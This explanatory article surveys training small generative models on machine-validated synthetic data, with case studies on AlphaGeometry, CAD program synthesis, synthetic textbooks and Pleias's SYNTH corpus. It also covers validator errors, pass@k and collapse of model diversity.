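# Training small generative models only on machine-validated synthetic data: benefits, distribution gaps and failure modes

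## What training only on validated synthetic data means

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new items of the same kind, such as sentences, computer code, images or proofs. Most generative models learn from material that people made, but a developer can instead use synthetic data, meaning examples that a program or another model generates. When training uses only validated synthetic data, a generator produces candidate examples and a validator, which can be any automatic procedure, accepts or rejects each one. The model being trained, called the student, learns only from the accepted examples.

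According to *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible* (2026), virtually all frontier language models now train on some text written by language models. Training only on synthetic data is much less common.

One example is text editing in spreadsheets. The student sees a few pairs of strings, such as "Zoe Lee" → "L" and "Al Roy" → "R", and must write a short program that turns the left side into the right. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) built data for this task by working backwards. A script samples a random program from a small language of string operations, runs it on made-up names, dates, emails and codes, and records the results. It discards programs that return an empty string or the unchanged input, which leaves about 70% of what it generates. The remaining pairs become the question, and the program that produced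 them becomes the answer. The script only has to run programs, which is easier than inferring them from their results, so it needs no skill at the task the student has to learn.

Training on validated synthetic data predates large language models. Devlin, Uesato and colleagues (2017), in *RobustFill*, sampled string programs at random because only a few hundred real examples existed. Geometry had a similar shortage because translating human proofs into a form that machines can check is expensive, as Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*. There are other motives besides scarcity. In the string example, every question comes with a checked answer, and only the computing budget limits the supply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes machine-written instructions as a cheaper substitute for human labour, and finds the most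 promise where outputs are easy to verify, as in mathematics, programming and games. Developers may also want more control over their data. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, argues that crawled web text gives them little say over content and that most of it is under copyright.

"Small" refers to a model's number of parameters, the values adjusted during training, and has no agreed upper limit. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA, calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical. In 2025, most models below 10 billion parameters met that definition. *Less Is More* (2026), which deals with phone applications, sets the limit at 3 billion, and *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, sets it at about 20 billion. The experiments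 most relevant to this subject use models of roughly 50 million to 14 billion parameters.

Language models usually train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, targeted dataset. Post-training is everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs instead of providing examples of them. A model trained from scratch on a corpus starts from random weights and has seen no other data.

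### Two senses of "exclusively"

That last definition matters because "exclusively synthetic" can describe two quite different training histories. A student may train from scratch on synthetic data, or it may pretrain on human text as usual and then train only on synthetic data.

AlphaGeometry, a geometry system by Trinh and colleagues, is a clear example of training from scratch. A symbolic engine derived 100 million theorems and proofs from random premises. The language model was pretrained on all of them, then fine-tuned on the roughly 9 million that need an auxiliary construction, such as an added midpoint. Neither stage used human proofs, although people wrote the engine's deduction rules.

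The models in *It's All Training* also start from random weights. They learn from SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens, with no separate post-training, and the smallest has 56 million parameters. Human writing still influences the corpus in two ways. First, generators derive the synthetic examples from seeds, which are real texts, problems or objects. The seeds for SYNTH are 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Second, the generators that write most of the corpus are versions of Gemma-3-12B, a model pretrained on human text, which the team fine-tuned on examples from a larger model. Validation is also looser than in geometry. The pipeline recomputes the answers to its arithmetic problems, but for factual questions it relies mainly on giving the generator the source passage rather than rejecting bad answers afterwards.

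Strozzi's string-editing student, Qwen3-4B, is an openly available model that had finished pretraining and some post-training before its training on synthetic strings. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, also start with finished Qwen3 models. A label such as "Zero Data", from the subtitle of *Absolute Zero* (2025), can badly mislead because it covers only the training that follows pretraining. That paper describes one language model that invents coding tasks and then solves them, with code execution as the check. When *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reran the method, it started with Qwen2.5-Coder models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, both already pretrained.

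A result of this second sort cannot show that human data are unnecessary. Subtracting the pretrained model's score does not isolate the effect of the synthetic data, because the gain also depends on the pretraining. If the student generates its own candidates, the validator can keep only what the student produces, and a student that never produced a valid program would have nothing to train on. Even when a script supplies the answers, a model that can already split a name into words has less to learn from them.

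The proper test would train a student with random initial weights on the same synthetic data and compare it with the pretrained student, but the result is hard to predict. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, made a similar comparison using human-written code. They found that starting from a pretrained language model sped up convergence but did not improve the results. They suggested that this was because the code dataset was so large (they trained on 100 billion tokens). That explanation would not apply to a dataset of a few thousand accepted answers.

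When a model is trained from scratch on a corpus that another model generated, success shows only that the student can do without direct training on human text, since the model that generated the corpus still needed it.

### Where the candidates come from

Three arrangements recur, and they differ in where the knowledge in the data originates.

A rule-based generator is a program that makes the examples, as in string editing and geometry. The labels are correct by construction unless the program has a bug. A more common problem is that the rules may never produce the inputs that people have.

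In the teacher method, a second model, usually larger than the student, writes the examples. This method can cover tasks that no one can reduce to rules, such as explaining a historical event, but the student also trains on any teacher mistakes that the validator misses.

In the remaining arrangement, the student retrains on its own accepted outputs. The usual method, rejection-sampling fine-tuning, samples many outputs from a model, keeps those that the validator accepts, and trains on them. In later rounds, Strozzi's student wrote programs for new tasks, which were run in an interpreter and kept only if they also worked on examples the student had not seen. Lee and Liang used no outside check. Their model answers seed questions that come without solutions, then judges its own answers through a series of prompts. An answer enters the training set only if it passes every repeated judgement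 at every stage.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, write the effect of the filter as a formula. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the student gives answer y to question x, and let a(x,y) be 1 if the validator accepts that answer and 0 if it does not. The accepted data then follow

π_acc(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) · a(x,y).

Suppose a student model generates wrong programs 60% of the time, one correct program 30% of the time and a different correct program 10% of the time. A perfect validator removes the wrong programs, so the two correct ones make up 75% and 25% of the remaining data. Their three-to-one ratio doesn't change, and any program that had probability zero still has probability zero.

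Li and colleagues draw their main distinction between training loops with an outside signal and loops without one. An exact validator or a fixed teacher carries information about the task that does not depend on the student's current state. A student that only recycles its own outputs has no such source, and they argue that its information about the task can stay level or fall but cannot rise. Lee and Liang's experiment seems to conflict with this, because the student is its own validator and yet the 4-billion-parameter model gained 16.7 points on held-out mathematics. The two results can both hold, because the argument limits how much information about the task the weights contain, whereas the test score measures how often the model uses that information successfully in a single attempt. The seed questions were also new input, so the loop was not completely closed.

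### Measuring the validator and the student

In the earlier example, "Zoe Lee" → "L" and "Al Roy" → "R", the intended program might be "first letter of the last word". But "third character from the end" also fits both pairs, because both surnames have three letters, and it fails on "Ana Silva". A validator that checks only those two pairs accepts this bad candidate, which is called a false positive. A false negative is a good candidate that the validator rejects. False positives of this type are common. Given 64 attempts per task, Strozzi's student found a program that fitted the visible pairs on 79.0% of the easier tasks, but found one that also held for unseen inputs on only 68.0%.

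Precision and recall summarise such errors. Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good, and recall is the share of good candidates that the validator accepts. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 programs, 400 of which are good, and the validator accepts 320 programs, including 304 of the good ones. Precision is then 304/320, or 95%, and recall is 304/400, or 76%.

Neither ratio registers what kinds of program got through. All 304 might deal with names, while users also bring dates and phone numbers. Coverage is the term for this: the share of the tasks or kinds of output needed in use that the training data contain. (Some papers, Strozzi's among them, use "coverage" for the share of test tasks that a model solves at least once, which is a property of the student and not of its data.)

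For the student, the standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by sampling n answers to a problem, with n at least as large as k, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

which they then average over all problems. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, so the fraction is the chance that k answers drawn from the n all turn out wrong. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5 it is 56/252, or about 0.22, and pass@5 is about 0.78. A tempting shortcut takes the observed success rate of 0.2 and computes 1 − 0.8⁵, which gives 0.67. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased. The formula has conditions of its own: *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that the samples must be independent and n reasonably large relative to k. Ten answers are enough for the arithmetic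 but thin for a real measurement, and Chen and colleagues used 200.

The choice of k in pass@k can reverse a conclusion about whether retraining helped. After two rounds of retraining on its own accepted programs, Strozzi's student model improved from 46.0% to 53.0% at pass@8 on the easier tasks, but fell from 68.0% to 61.5% at pass@64. The model could solve fewer tasks after retraining, although it produced right answers more often on those it could solve.

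### Model collapse and mode collapse

Model collapse is the decline in a model's quality or variety when models repeatedly train on model outputs. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes an early form, in which rare cases disappear, from a late form, in which the outputs bear little resemblance to the original data and often vary far less. Finite samples are the main cause. An item with a probability below one in a million appears less than once, on average, in a million samples, and if it is missing from the samples, the next model can't learn it from them.

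Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers by hand and found eight definitions of "model collapse", some of them incompatible, so saying that a model "collapsed" means little without a definition. In one case they describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round of retraining and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but another team looked at the same graph and disagreed because the error had stopped rising.

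Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds and other valid kinds are lost. Schaeffer and colleagues include it among their eight definitions of model collapse, but it can happen without repeated rounds of retraining. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) compared pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned models wrote markedly less varied stories. They attribute the loss to fine-tuning data that is much narrower than the pretraining text. If they are right, a student model trained from scratch on a narrow set of accepted examples is even worse off, because it never learned the broader range.

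A validator that scores one candidate at a time cannot detect a loss of variety. According to *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), each output of a collapsed model may be good, and the defect shows only across many outputs. Not every loss of variety is a defect, however. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separates the loss due to removing wrong answers from real narrowing among correct ones. For example, if a student model that used to write forty different programs for a task now writes ten, the loss includes real narrowing only if some of the missing thirty worked.

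## Training data made by programs and symbolic engines

The strictest form of validated synthetic data uses explicit rules to produce every example and an exact check to confirm it. Work on olympiad geometry and mechanical part design shows what a student model can and cannot learn from such data.

### How AlphaGeometry made its theorems

AlphaGeometry, which Trinh and colleagues published in January 2024, combines a small language model with a symbolic engine that applies fixed rules of deduction. The engine is fast, but it can only derive facts about points already in the diagram, and many proofs need an extra point. For example, adding the midpoint D of the base BC helps to prove that the base angles of an isosceles triangle ABC are equal. There are infinitely many such auxiliary constructions, and the language model's only task during a proof is to suggest good ones.

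To learn this, the model needs problems paired with the right extra points. To make them, a script first draws a diagram one object at a time, picking each step uniformly at random from a fixed list of constructions, such as the incentre of a triangle, or a point X that makes the angle ABX a given size. Because the script defines every new point from points that already exist, the premises cannot contradict each other. The team sampled nearly a billion sets of premises this way and used no human-written problems.

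The engine then derives everything it can from each set. One half applies rules of the form "if X, then Y" to facts about collinear points, equal segments and so on. The other half writes equalities between angles, distances and ratios as linear equations (ratios become linear after taking logarithms) and solves them together. For example, a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d imply that a + c equals both 2b and 2d, so b = d, which may be a new fact about the diagram. Each half works on the other's results until neither produces anything new, which usually takes a few seconds and at most a few minutes.

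The output is a network that links each fact to the facts it was derived from. For any fact, the program traces these links back to collect the premises and steps that the fact depends on, keeping the set as small as it can. The fact becomes a theorem, the premises its hypotheses and the steps its proof.

The same bookkeeping identifies the auxiliary points, which appear in the collected premises but aren't needed to state the theorem. In one example from Trinh and colleagues, the theorem is that the line HA is perpendicular to BC, and the proof uses two points, D and E, that aren't needed to draw either line. The program moves D and E from the hypotheses into the proof. In the finished example they appear to have been added to prove the theorem, although the script placed them before there was a theorem to prove. As with Strozzi's string programs, the script generates examples in the easy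 direction to provide training data for the hard one. Finally, the program deletes subsets of the auxiliary points and reruns the engine, so that only points the proof needs remain.

In 72 hours on 100,000 processors, the team generated about 500 million examples, of which 100 million were distinct. They wrote each one as a line of text containing the premises, the conclusion and the proof, in that order. They trained a 151-million-parameter model from scratch on these lines, then trained it further on the 9 million proofs that contain auxiliary points.

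AlphaGeometry first runs its engine on a new problem. If the engine fails, the model proposes a point and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. This repeats for up to 16 rounds, and the search keeps the 512 most promising sets of additions. Because the engine writes all the deductions, a useless suggestion wastes time but does not make a proof wrong.

### What the trained model added

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and it solved 25. The best earlier solver, an algebraic procedure from the 1970s called Wu's method, solved 10 with up to 48 hours per problem. AlphaGeometry2 has since passed these scores. General-purpose language models solved none of the 30 problems at the time, but they have also become strong at olympiad problems.

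The comparisons within the experiment are still informative because they all use the same engine. The engine alone solved 14 problems. With hand-written rules for adding points and the same computing budget as AlphaGeometry, it solved 18. With the trained model in place of those rules, it solved 25. A model trained only on the 9 million proofs with auxiliary points reached 21, so the other 91 million proofs helped, even though the model never has to write their deduction steps during a search. Perhaps they taught it what the engine can already do without help. A model trained on a fifth of the data also reached 21.

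A later experiment suggests that the language model contributed less to AlphaGeometry's results than it first appeared. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025) built an engine about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and gave it random auxiliary points, without using a neural network. It solved 25 of the 30 problems, as many as AlphaGeometry. Favoring points that lie on several lines or circles at once raised the score to 28. On a new set of 409 problems, with roughly equal numbers of engine runs, AlphaGeometry solved 43.3%, the random method 49.9% and the method favoring certain points 64.3%.

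Random guessing with a better engine therefore solved more problems than the trained model with a worse one. Training still helped. With the same engine, the trained model solved seven more problems than the hand-written rules. Duan and colleagues did not run the trained model with their own engine, a test that would show how much the training adds.

They also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 published proofs is wrong. Its ninth step assumes that three points lie on a line, which nothing earlier in the proof establishes. They suspect an implementation mistake. Even an exact check is reliable only if its code is correct, and if the fault lies in the engine's deductions, the same engine may have put false proofs into the training data.

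### The problems the first system could not state

The 30 test problems were the ones that AlphaGeometry's formal language could express. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) counted all the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, which come to 50 after some are split. The first system's success rate is 54% on these 50 problems, compared with 83% on the original 30.

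| IMO geometry problems, 2000–2024 | AlphaGeometry | AlphaGeometry2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the formal language | 17 | 6 |
| Attempted without success | 6 | 2 |
| Solved | 27 | 42 |

Most of the problems that the original AlphaGeometry failed to solve were ones it could not attempt. Its language had nine basic statements, such as "these four points lie on a circle". It could not express problems that involved finding the size of an angle, adding lengths or moving a point. It also defined each point by at most two conditions, which ruled out problems where, for example, the incentre I of a triangle must also satisfy IA = 2·IB. AlphaGeometry2 allows all of these, and the share of problems it can state rises from 66% to 88%. At least nine of its 42 solutions are to problems that the old language could not express.

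The model also needed examples of the new statements, and the old script could not produce any about movement. The new script records which other points control the position of each point in a random diagram. Suppose the engine proves that a, b, c and d lie on one circle, and d depends on some point that has no influence on a, b or c. Moving that point can then move d only along the fixed circle through a, b and c, and the script stores this as a theorem. The team worked out 17 such cases by hand.

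Chervonyi and colleagues also doubled the size of the random diagrams, made the longest proofs about ten times as long, and increased the total to around 300 million theorems. They raised the share of proofs with auxiliary points from 9% to half. They made the engine more than 300 times faster, cutting the average run on a set of hard problems from about 1,180 seconds to 3.4. The engine can now also handle two names for the same point. This allows a common way of proving that the intersection of two lines lies on a circle, which is to define a second point where one of the lines meets the circle and then prove that the two points coincide.

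The published results separate the contributions of only some of the changes. The new engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems, compared with 14 for the old one. With a language model and the original style of search, the new system solves 38, up from 27, but this gain combines the effects of the new language, data, engine and model, so the effect of the data alone is unknown. Running several differently configured searches at once and letting them share the facts they prove solves four more, for a total of 42. The system learned quickly at first, solving 27 problems after about 200 million tokens of training, a tiny part of the full run.

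The eight remaining failures have two causes. Six problems involve inequalities or a variable number of points, which the language still cannot express. Chervonyi and colleagues wrote several pages of rules that an engine would need for inequalities but did not implement them. The other two problems need advanced techniques, such as inversion, that the engine lacks. Proofs without those techniques exist in principle, but they would be longer and need more auxiliary points.

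### Students with and without pretraining

Chervonyi and colleagues also used AlphaGeometry2's synthetic data to compare a pretrained model with one trained from scratch, which most work in this area does not do. They fine-tuned a 3.3-billion-parameter Gemini model, already trained on public mathematics datasets, on the geometry data. It started with a lower error than a model of the same size with random initial weights, but after 200 billion tokens the difference had vanished, and the two performed equally well on the IMO problems. Chen and colleagues saw the same pattern with human-written code.

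The two geometry models succeeded about equally often, but the mathematical pretraining slightly changed which auxiliary points the model proposed. A search that used both models solved more problems than either did alone.

With less data, pretraining probably matters more. In *Euclid-Omni*, Li, Bi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model pretrained on mathematics, on only 100,000 synthetic problems. Together with their own engine, it solved 22 of the original 30 problems. AlphaGeometry had needed 20 million examples to reach 21 and 100 million to reach 25. The comparison is loose, because the Qwen model has about 46 times as many parameters as AlphaGeometry's, and the *Euclid-Omni* engine solves 16 problems unaided, compared with 14 for AlphaGeometry's. General ability was not enough without geometry training, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received only instructions,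 reached only 17 with the *Euclid-Omni* engine. The most likely explanation is that pretraining can substitute for synthetic data when the data are scarce and stops mattering once there are hundreds of millions of examples, but this rests on two quite different systems.

### Random solids written as Python code

Computer-aided design (CAD) software stores a part as a series of steps, such as drawing a flat outline, pushing it out into a solid (an extrusion), cutting a hole, and rounding off an edge (a fillet). Recovering those steps from a scan of a finished object would let an engineer edit the part, but few design histories are public, and most of those contain only outlines and extrusions.

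Rukhovich, Dupont and colleagues (2024), in *CAD-Recode*, generated the histories at random instead. Their script combines three to eight circles and rotated rectangles by adding some and cutting others away, then extracts the resulting outline. It extrudes the outlines from randomly placed planes, merges the solids and scales the result to a standard size. Then it writes the steps as a short program for CadQuery, a Python library for CAD.

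The validator runs each program, uses a standard CAD tool to check that the result is a valid solid, and removes duplicates. One million programs passed. The model trained on them is Qwen2-1.5B, a language model whose pretraining included Python code. A small added component turns 256 points from an object's surface into input. Training took about 12 hours on one GPU.

The main measure is intersection over union, which is the volume shared by the original and the reconstruction divided by the total volume they cover together. Rukhovich and colleagues also trained the same student on 160,000 human-designed models from the DeepCAD collection, so the two training sets can be compared directly.

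| Training data | Overlap on DeepCAD (%) | Overlap on Fusion 360 (%) | Overlap on CC3D, real scans (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160,000 human-designed models | 80.7 | 67.6 | 56.4 |
| 160,000 random models | 88.3 | 82.0 | 69.0 |
| 1 million random models | 92.0 | 87.8 | 74.2 |

The model performed better when trained on random shapes than on the same number of human designs, even when the test shapes came from the human collection. Rukhovich and colleagues attribute this to the control that a script gives over which features appear. The random shapes also tend to have more faces and edges than the human designs, so the improvement may have come from training on harder examples. The result does not show that random shapes are sufficient on their own, because the model could already write Python.

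These scores also depend on a second check at test time. The student model generates ten programs per object, and the system keeps the one whose shape is closest to the input points. With only one program per object, the overlap on real scans drops from 74.2% to 65.6%, and the share of programs that produce no valid model rises from 0.3% to 16.8%.

The shapes in the DeepCAD and Fusion 360 tests are built from outlines and extrusions, the same operations the script uses. Some of the scanned objects have rounded edges or parts made by spinning an outline around an axis, and the student does worse on these. Rukhovich and colleagues attribute this to the generator, which never makes such shapes.

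### A language model in place of the script

One remedy is to write a better script. *Zero-to-CAD* (Ataei, Askari and colleagues, 2026) instead replaces the script with a language model, gpt-oss-120b. This method is not strictly free of human data, because the model learned from human text what a bracket or a gear looks like. But no human design histories go into the dataset, and a program still accepts or rejects each design.

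The model first writes short descriptions of parts in 65 categories, usually 200 at a time to avoid repeating itself. For each description it then writes CadQuery code, runs it, reads any error message, looks up the documentation and tries again. It is instructed not to simplify the part just to make the error go away. The validator requires a single connected solid with positive volume, no self-intersections and at least seven faces, and the part must export to two standard file formats. It accepted 999,633 programs, only 22.3% of them on the first attempt, and the average was 3.3 attempts. Producing them required processing about 60 billion tokens.

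Zero-to-CAD's programs use many operations that CAD-Recode lacks, including fillets, hollowed shells and smooth transitions between outlines. Ataei and colleagues compared both datasets with ABC, a large collection of human-designed shapes without building histories. They counted an ABC shape as covered if some synthetic part looked about as similar to it as its fifth-closest neighbour within ABC. By this measure, Zero-to-CAD covers 57.2% of the shapes and CAD-Recode covers 45.3%. They also found that 56.3% of CAD-Recode's models consist of separate pieces, though its validator had accepted these models as valid geometry.

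The student, Qwen3-VL-2B, is a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters that accepts both images and text. It takes eight pictures of a part and generates the code in one go. After fine-tuning, 82.1% of its programs for held-out Zero-to-CAD parts worked, and those had an average overlap of 0.747, compared with 6.6% and 0.184 before fine-tuning. On human-designed parts from ABC, the fine-tuned model's figures were 61.0% and 0.377.

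That last overlap is slightly higher than the 0.344 scored by GPT-5.2, a much larger general-purpose model, but GPT-5.2 produced working code more often (66.2% of the time). If failed programs count as zero overlap, both models average about 0.23. These figures are not directly comparable with CAD-Recode's because the two student models take different inputs and were evaluated on different tests.

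The drop from 0.747 to 0.377 is steep for a dataset with such varied operations, though further training on real shapes might reduce it. The validator also removed some good parts. A plain box has six faces and a cylinder has three, which is too few for either to appear in the data. The test on human designs can't reveal this omission because Ataei and colleagues excluded every shape with fewer than seven faces from the test too.

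### The limit set by a generator's grammar

Every generator has a grammar, meaning the objects and operations it can use and the ways it can combine them. An example outside the grammar has probability zero, and by Li, Sun and Deng's formula for accepted data, it stays at zero whichever validator is used. This explains why AlphaGeometry could not describe moving points and why CAD-Recode, whose script never generates fillets, has no parts with rounded edges.

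A model trained on generated data can solve problems well beyond its training examples, as long as they stay within the generator's grammar. None of the 30 olympiad problems used to test AlphaGeometry appeared among its 100 million training theorems, but it solved most of them by combining constructions it had learned separately.

For this reason, a test set from the same generator can greatly overstate a model's ability. In *FllumaOne*, Zhan (2026) generated 100,000 CAD programs from 53 templates, checked each one in CAD software and fine-tuned the pretrained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 80,000 of them. Given descriptions of 10,000 held-out parts, the model wrote code that built successfully 99.97% of the time. The training and test sets shared every template family, though no individual programs. Zhan notes that the score measures interpolation within the generator's distribution, not performance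 on unseen templates. A fairer test would hold out whole template families.

In geometry, the engine further limits the data because a true statement becomes a training example only if the engine can prove it. Theorems that need inversion are therefore excluded, even when the language can express them. Li and colleagues propose adding well-known results such as Menelaus' theorem to the rules of Euclid-Omni's engine, which could let it prove more theorems and so produce a wider range of training examples.

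Other examples are possible but very rare. Only about 0.05% of AlphaGeometry's training proofs were longer than its average proof for the test problems, because uniform random choices mostly produce short proofs. More sampling helps with rare examples, and so does changing the proportions, as Chervonyi and colleagues did with auxiliary points. Neither helps when an operation is missing. Someone has to notice the gap and write the new rule, which in geometry means changing the formal language, the engine and the script together.

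Pretraining did not remove the limit for the CAD-Recode student. It had probably seen code for many other operations in pretraining, but after fine-tuning, its programs followed the patterns of the script.

When a language model generates the programs, they can use almost everything in CadQuery, and the limit becomes what the model tends to write. This range is wider but harder to inspect. Anyone can read CAD-Recode's script and see that it has no fillets, but finding that 43% of human-designed shapes have no close match in Zero-to-CAD required comparing it with a million real shapes.

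## Training text written by larger language models

Software can check whether a CAD program builds a valid solid, but it can't decide as cleanly whether a paragraph of general text is true, clear and worth learning from. Automatic checks on general text cover narrower properties, such as whether a document duplicates another or overlaps with a test set, and a false paragraph can pass all of them. Developers therefore put most of their effort into the generator, by choosing the model, giving it a source to work from and varying its instructions. Some student models trained only on the resulting text do well, but their success is much weaker evidence about validation than about synthetic text, because these pipelines reject so little.

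### Synthetic textbooks

Microsoft's phi-1.5, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, was an early and influential attempt. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) selected 20,000 topics and had language models write about 20 billion tokens of textbook-style prose on science, daily life and common sense. They included samples of web text in the prompts to make the output more varied. They do not describe a validator. They trained phi-1.5 from random weights, but its data were not wholly synthetic because they included 6 billion tokens of real code.

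The team also trained the same architecture only on filtered web text and code. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, phi-1.5 scored 73.4% and the web model 60.4%. On school mathematics problems, phi-1.5 scored 40.2% by writing short programs, and the web model scored below 3%. Both scored about 48% on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene. A third version, trained on both kinds of text, wrote correct programs more often than phi-1.5 (41.4% against 34.1% on one coding test). Microsoft's *Phi-2* describes a successor that was also trained on both synthetic text and selected web pages.

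In 2024, Hugging Face made a similar open corpus, Cosmopedia, which contains 25 billion tokens written by Mixtral 8x7B. A copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms lists two cleaning steps, which remove near-duplicates and documents that share word sequences with evaluation benchmarks but don't test whether statements are true.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) compared synthetic textbooks with synthetic rewrites of web pages. They trained over 1,000 models from scratch, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model rewrote web pages in clear, encyclopaedic English or as questions and answers, and wrote new textbook chapters on subjects taken from web pages. The researchers filtered its output only lightly, using rules.

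The measure was loss on held-out human text, which falls as a model gets better at predicting the next token. Training on rewritten pages alone reduced loss no faster than training on ordinary, unfiltered web text, and training on textbooks alone did notably worse. A mixture of one-third rewritten pages and two-thirds web text reached the same loss as pure web text five to ten times faster at the larger data budgets. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% in small runs and grew with scale.

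Vocabulary may be part of the explanation. Some tokens that are common in the test texts, including a double line break and certain Danish and Turkish words, were rare or absent in some training sets, and the loss on them was high. But a close vocabulary match isn't enough, because plain web text matched the test texts most closely and still did worse than the mixtures.

Loss on human text is also a harsh test for a student trained only on synthetic text. It measures how well the student imitates human writing, including habits that a question-answering system, for example, does not need. Kang and colleagues accept that loss is not the final goal and recommend adding task benchmarks.

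Synthetic text can lower even the loss on real web text when real text is scarce. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), a 300-million-parameter student had only 200 million tokens of real web text. Adding text from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct improved its predictions of real web pages, and adding more improved them further. Here too, the student trained on a mix of real and synthetic text, not on synthetic text alone.

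### How Pleias made SYNTH

SYNTH, the Pleias corpus, contains no web-crawled text. *It's All Training* attributes the weakness of earlier textbook corpora to their reliance on a single kind of prompt, and most of SYNTH's design is meant to avoid that.

Wikipedia's editors list 50,000 of the 58,698 seed articles as vital, and the rest cover more specialised subjects such as law, medicine and chemistry. The pipeline also uses some smaller sources, including 3,727 Wikibooks pages, mostly about cooking. It uses every section of the 10,000 most important articles, but only the opening summary of the other 40,000 vital articles. It uses each seed passage 100 times.

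First, a query model writes a question about the passage. The team had tried giving one large model a rotating set of instructions, but its questions converged on a narrow range of phrasings. So a script now randomly selects the type of question, its difficulty, the kind of reader, the language, the kind of result and, in newer data, the style. For example, the query model might have to write a fairly difficult comparison question in Polish from a layperson. Type, difficulty, reader and result alone allow 216 combinations.

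If every question comes from a passage that answers it, the student learns to treat every question as answerable. The "result" constraint addresses this in SYNTH, where 20% of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. Half of these have a negative result, and the rest are absurd or ambiguous.

A second model then receives the question, the seed passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the seed collection, and writes reasoning and an answer. In these examples, the student trains on the question, reasoning and answer but not the passages, so it has to store the facts in its weights. The reasoning uses a compressed notation with symbols for high and low confidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model from Google, produced 81,264 outputs to train the helper models for the various tasks.

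The arithmetic problems are about 3,000 formalised exercises with the numbers changed, and the pipeline recomputes their answers. This ensures the final number is correct, but a language model still writes the reasoning that leads to it. For factual answers, the main safeguard is the source passage, which a model can misread.

Pleias's announcement of the corpus, *SYNTH* (2025), adds that some of the pipelines used formal checks or a language model as judge, which introduces errors of its own. Discarding bad reasoning generally improved the student models, even though it left less data. This is the most direct evidence about validation from SYNTH, but the announcement doesn't give the size of the gain or the number of rejected examples. Pleias left out code, which a program can check by running it, because the infrastructure would have delayed the release.

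### What the SYNTH models learned

Pleias trained three ordinary (dense) student models, with 56, 321 and 594 million parameters, and a mixture-of-experts model, which has 13.2 billion parameters but uses only 1.05 billion for each token. The dense models trained on between 158 and 200 billion tokens, about two passes through the corpus, and the mixture-of-experts model trained on about 50 billion.

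To separate the effect of the data from that of the architecture, Pleias trained two more models with the same architecture and size as the 594-million-parameter one, for the same number of steps. It trained one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. *It's All Training* calls both "web models", though neither corpus resembles a general web crawl. At first the two models could not produce valid multiple-choice answers, so Pleias trained both further on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 exam questions.

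| Training text | Average on 22 multiple-choice tests (%) | Average on 8 open-ended tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |

Random guessing scores 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, so the two models trained on human text barely did better than guessing. Scores that low don't show whether a model lacks the knowledge or can't use it in this format. The open-ended results are better evidence because the model writes its own answer. The SYNTH student still had an advantage there, because it had practised answering questions through most of its training, while the other two had done so only briefly at the end.

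The written reasoning accounts for little of the lead. When *It's All Training* repeated the SYNTH run without the reasoning, the multiple-choice average was 41.8% and the open-ended average was 22.0%. The losses were mostly in truthfulness and in questions about nuclear engineering. But according to the model card for Pleias' *Baguettotron*, the 321-million-parameter student, switching off reasoning in a model that trained with it lowers performance on most tasks, especially the recall of encyclopaedic facts.

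The comparison holds training compute roughly equal but leaves out the compute used to write the corpus. Pre-training the SYNTH model took 843 GPU-hours, and its share of the generation compute, split among the four students, was another 1,536. The human-text models needed about 945 and 1,019 GPU-hours in total, so the SYNTH model scored better but used more than twice as much compute. That gap shrinks with each additional model trained on the same corpus.

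Pleias also tested the models' factual accuracy by asking each one "What do you know about...?" for 500 subjects from the seed articles, such as the Roman general Scipio Africanus. A language model split the answers into single claims and checked them against the subject's Wikipedia article. Of the claims that the article either supported or contradicted, the 594-million-parameter student got 79.3% right. Qwen3-0.6B, a model of similar size trained on about 36 trillion tokens, got 65.7% right.

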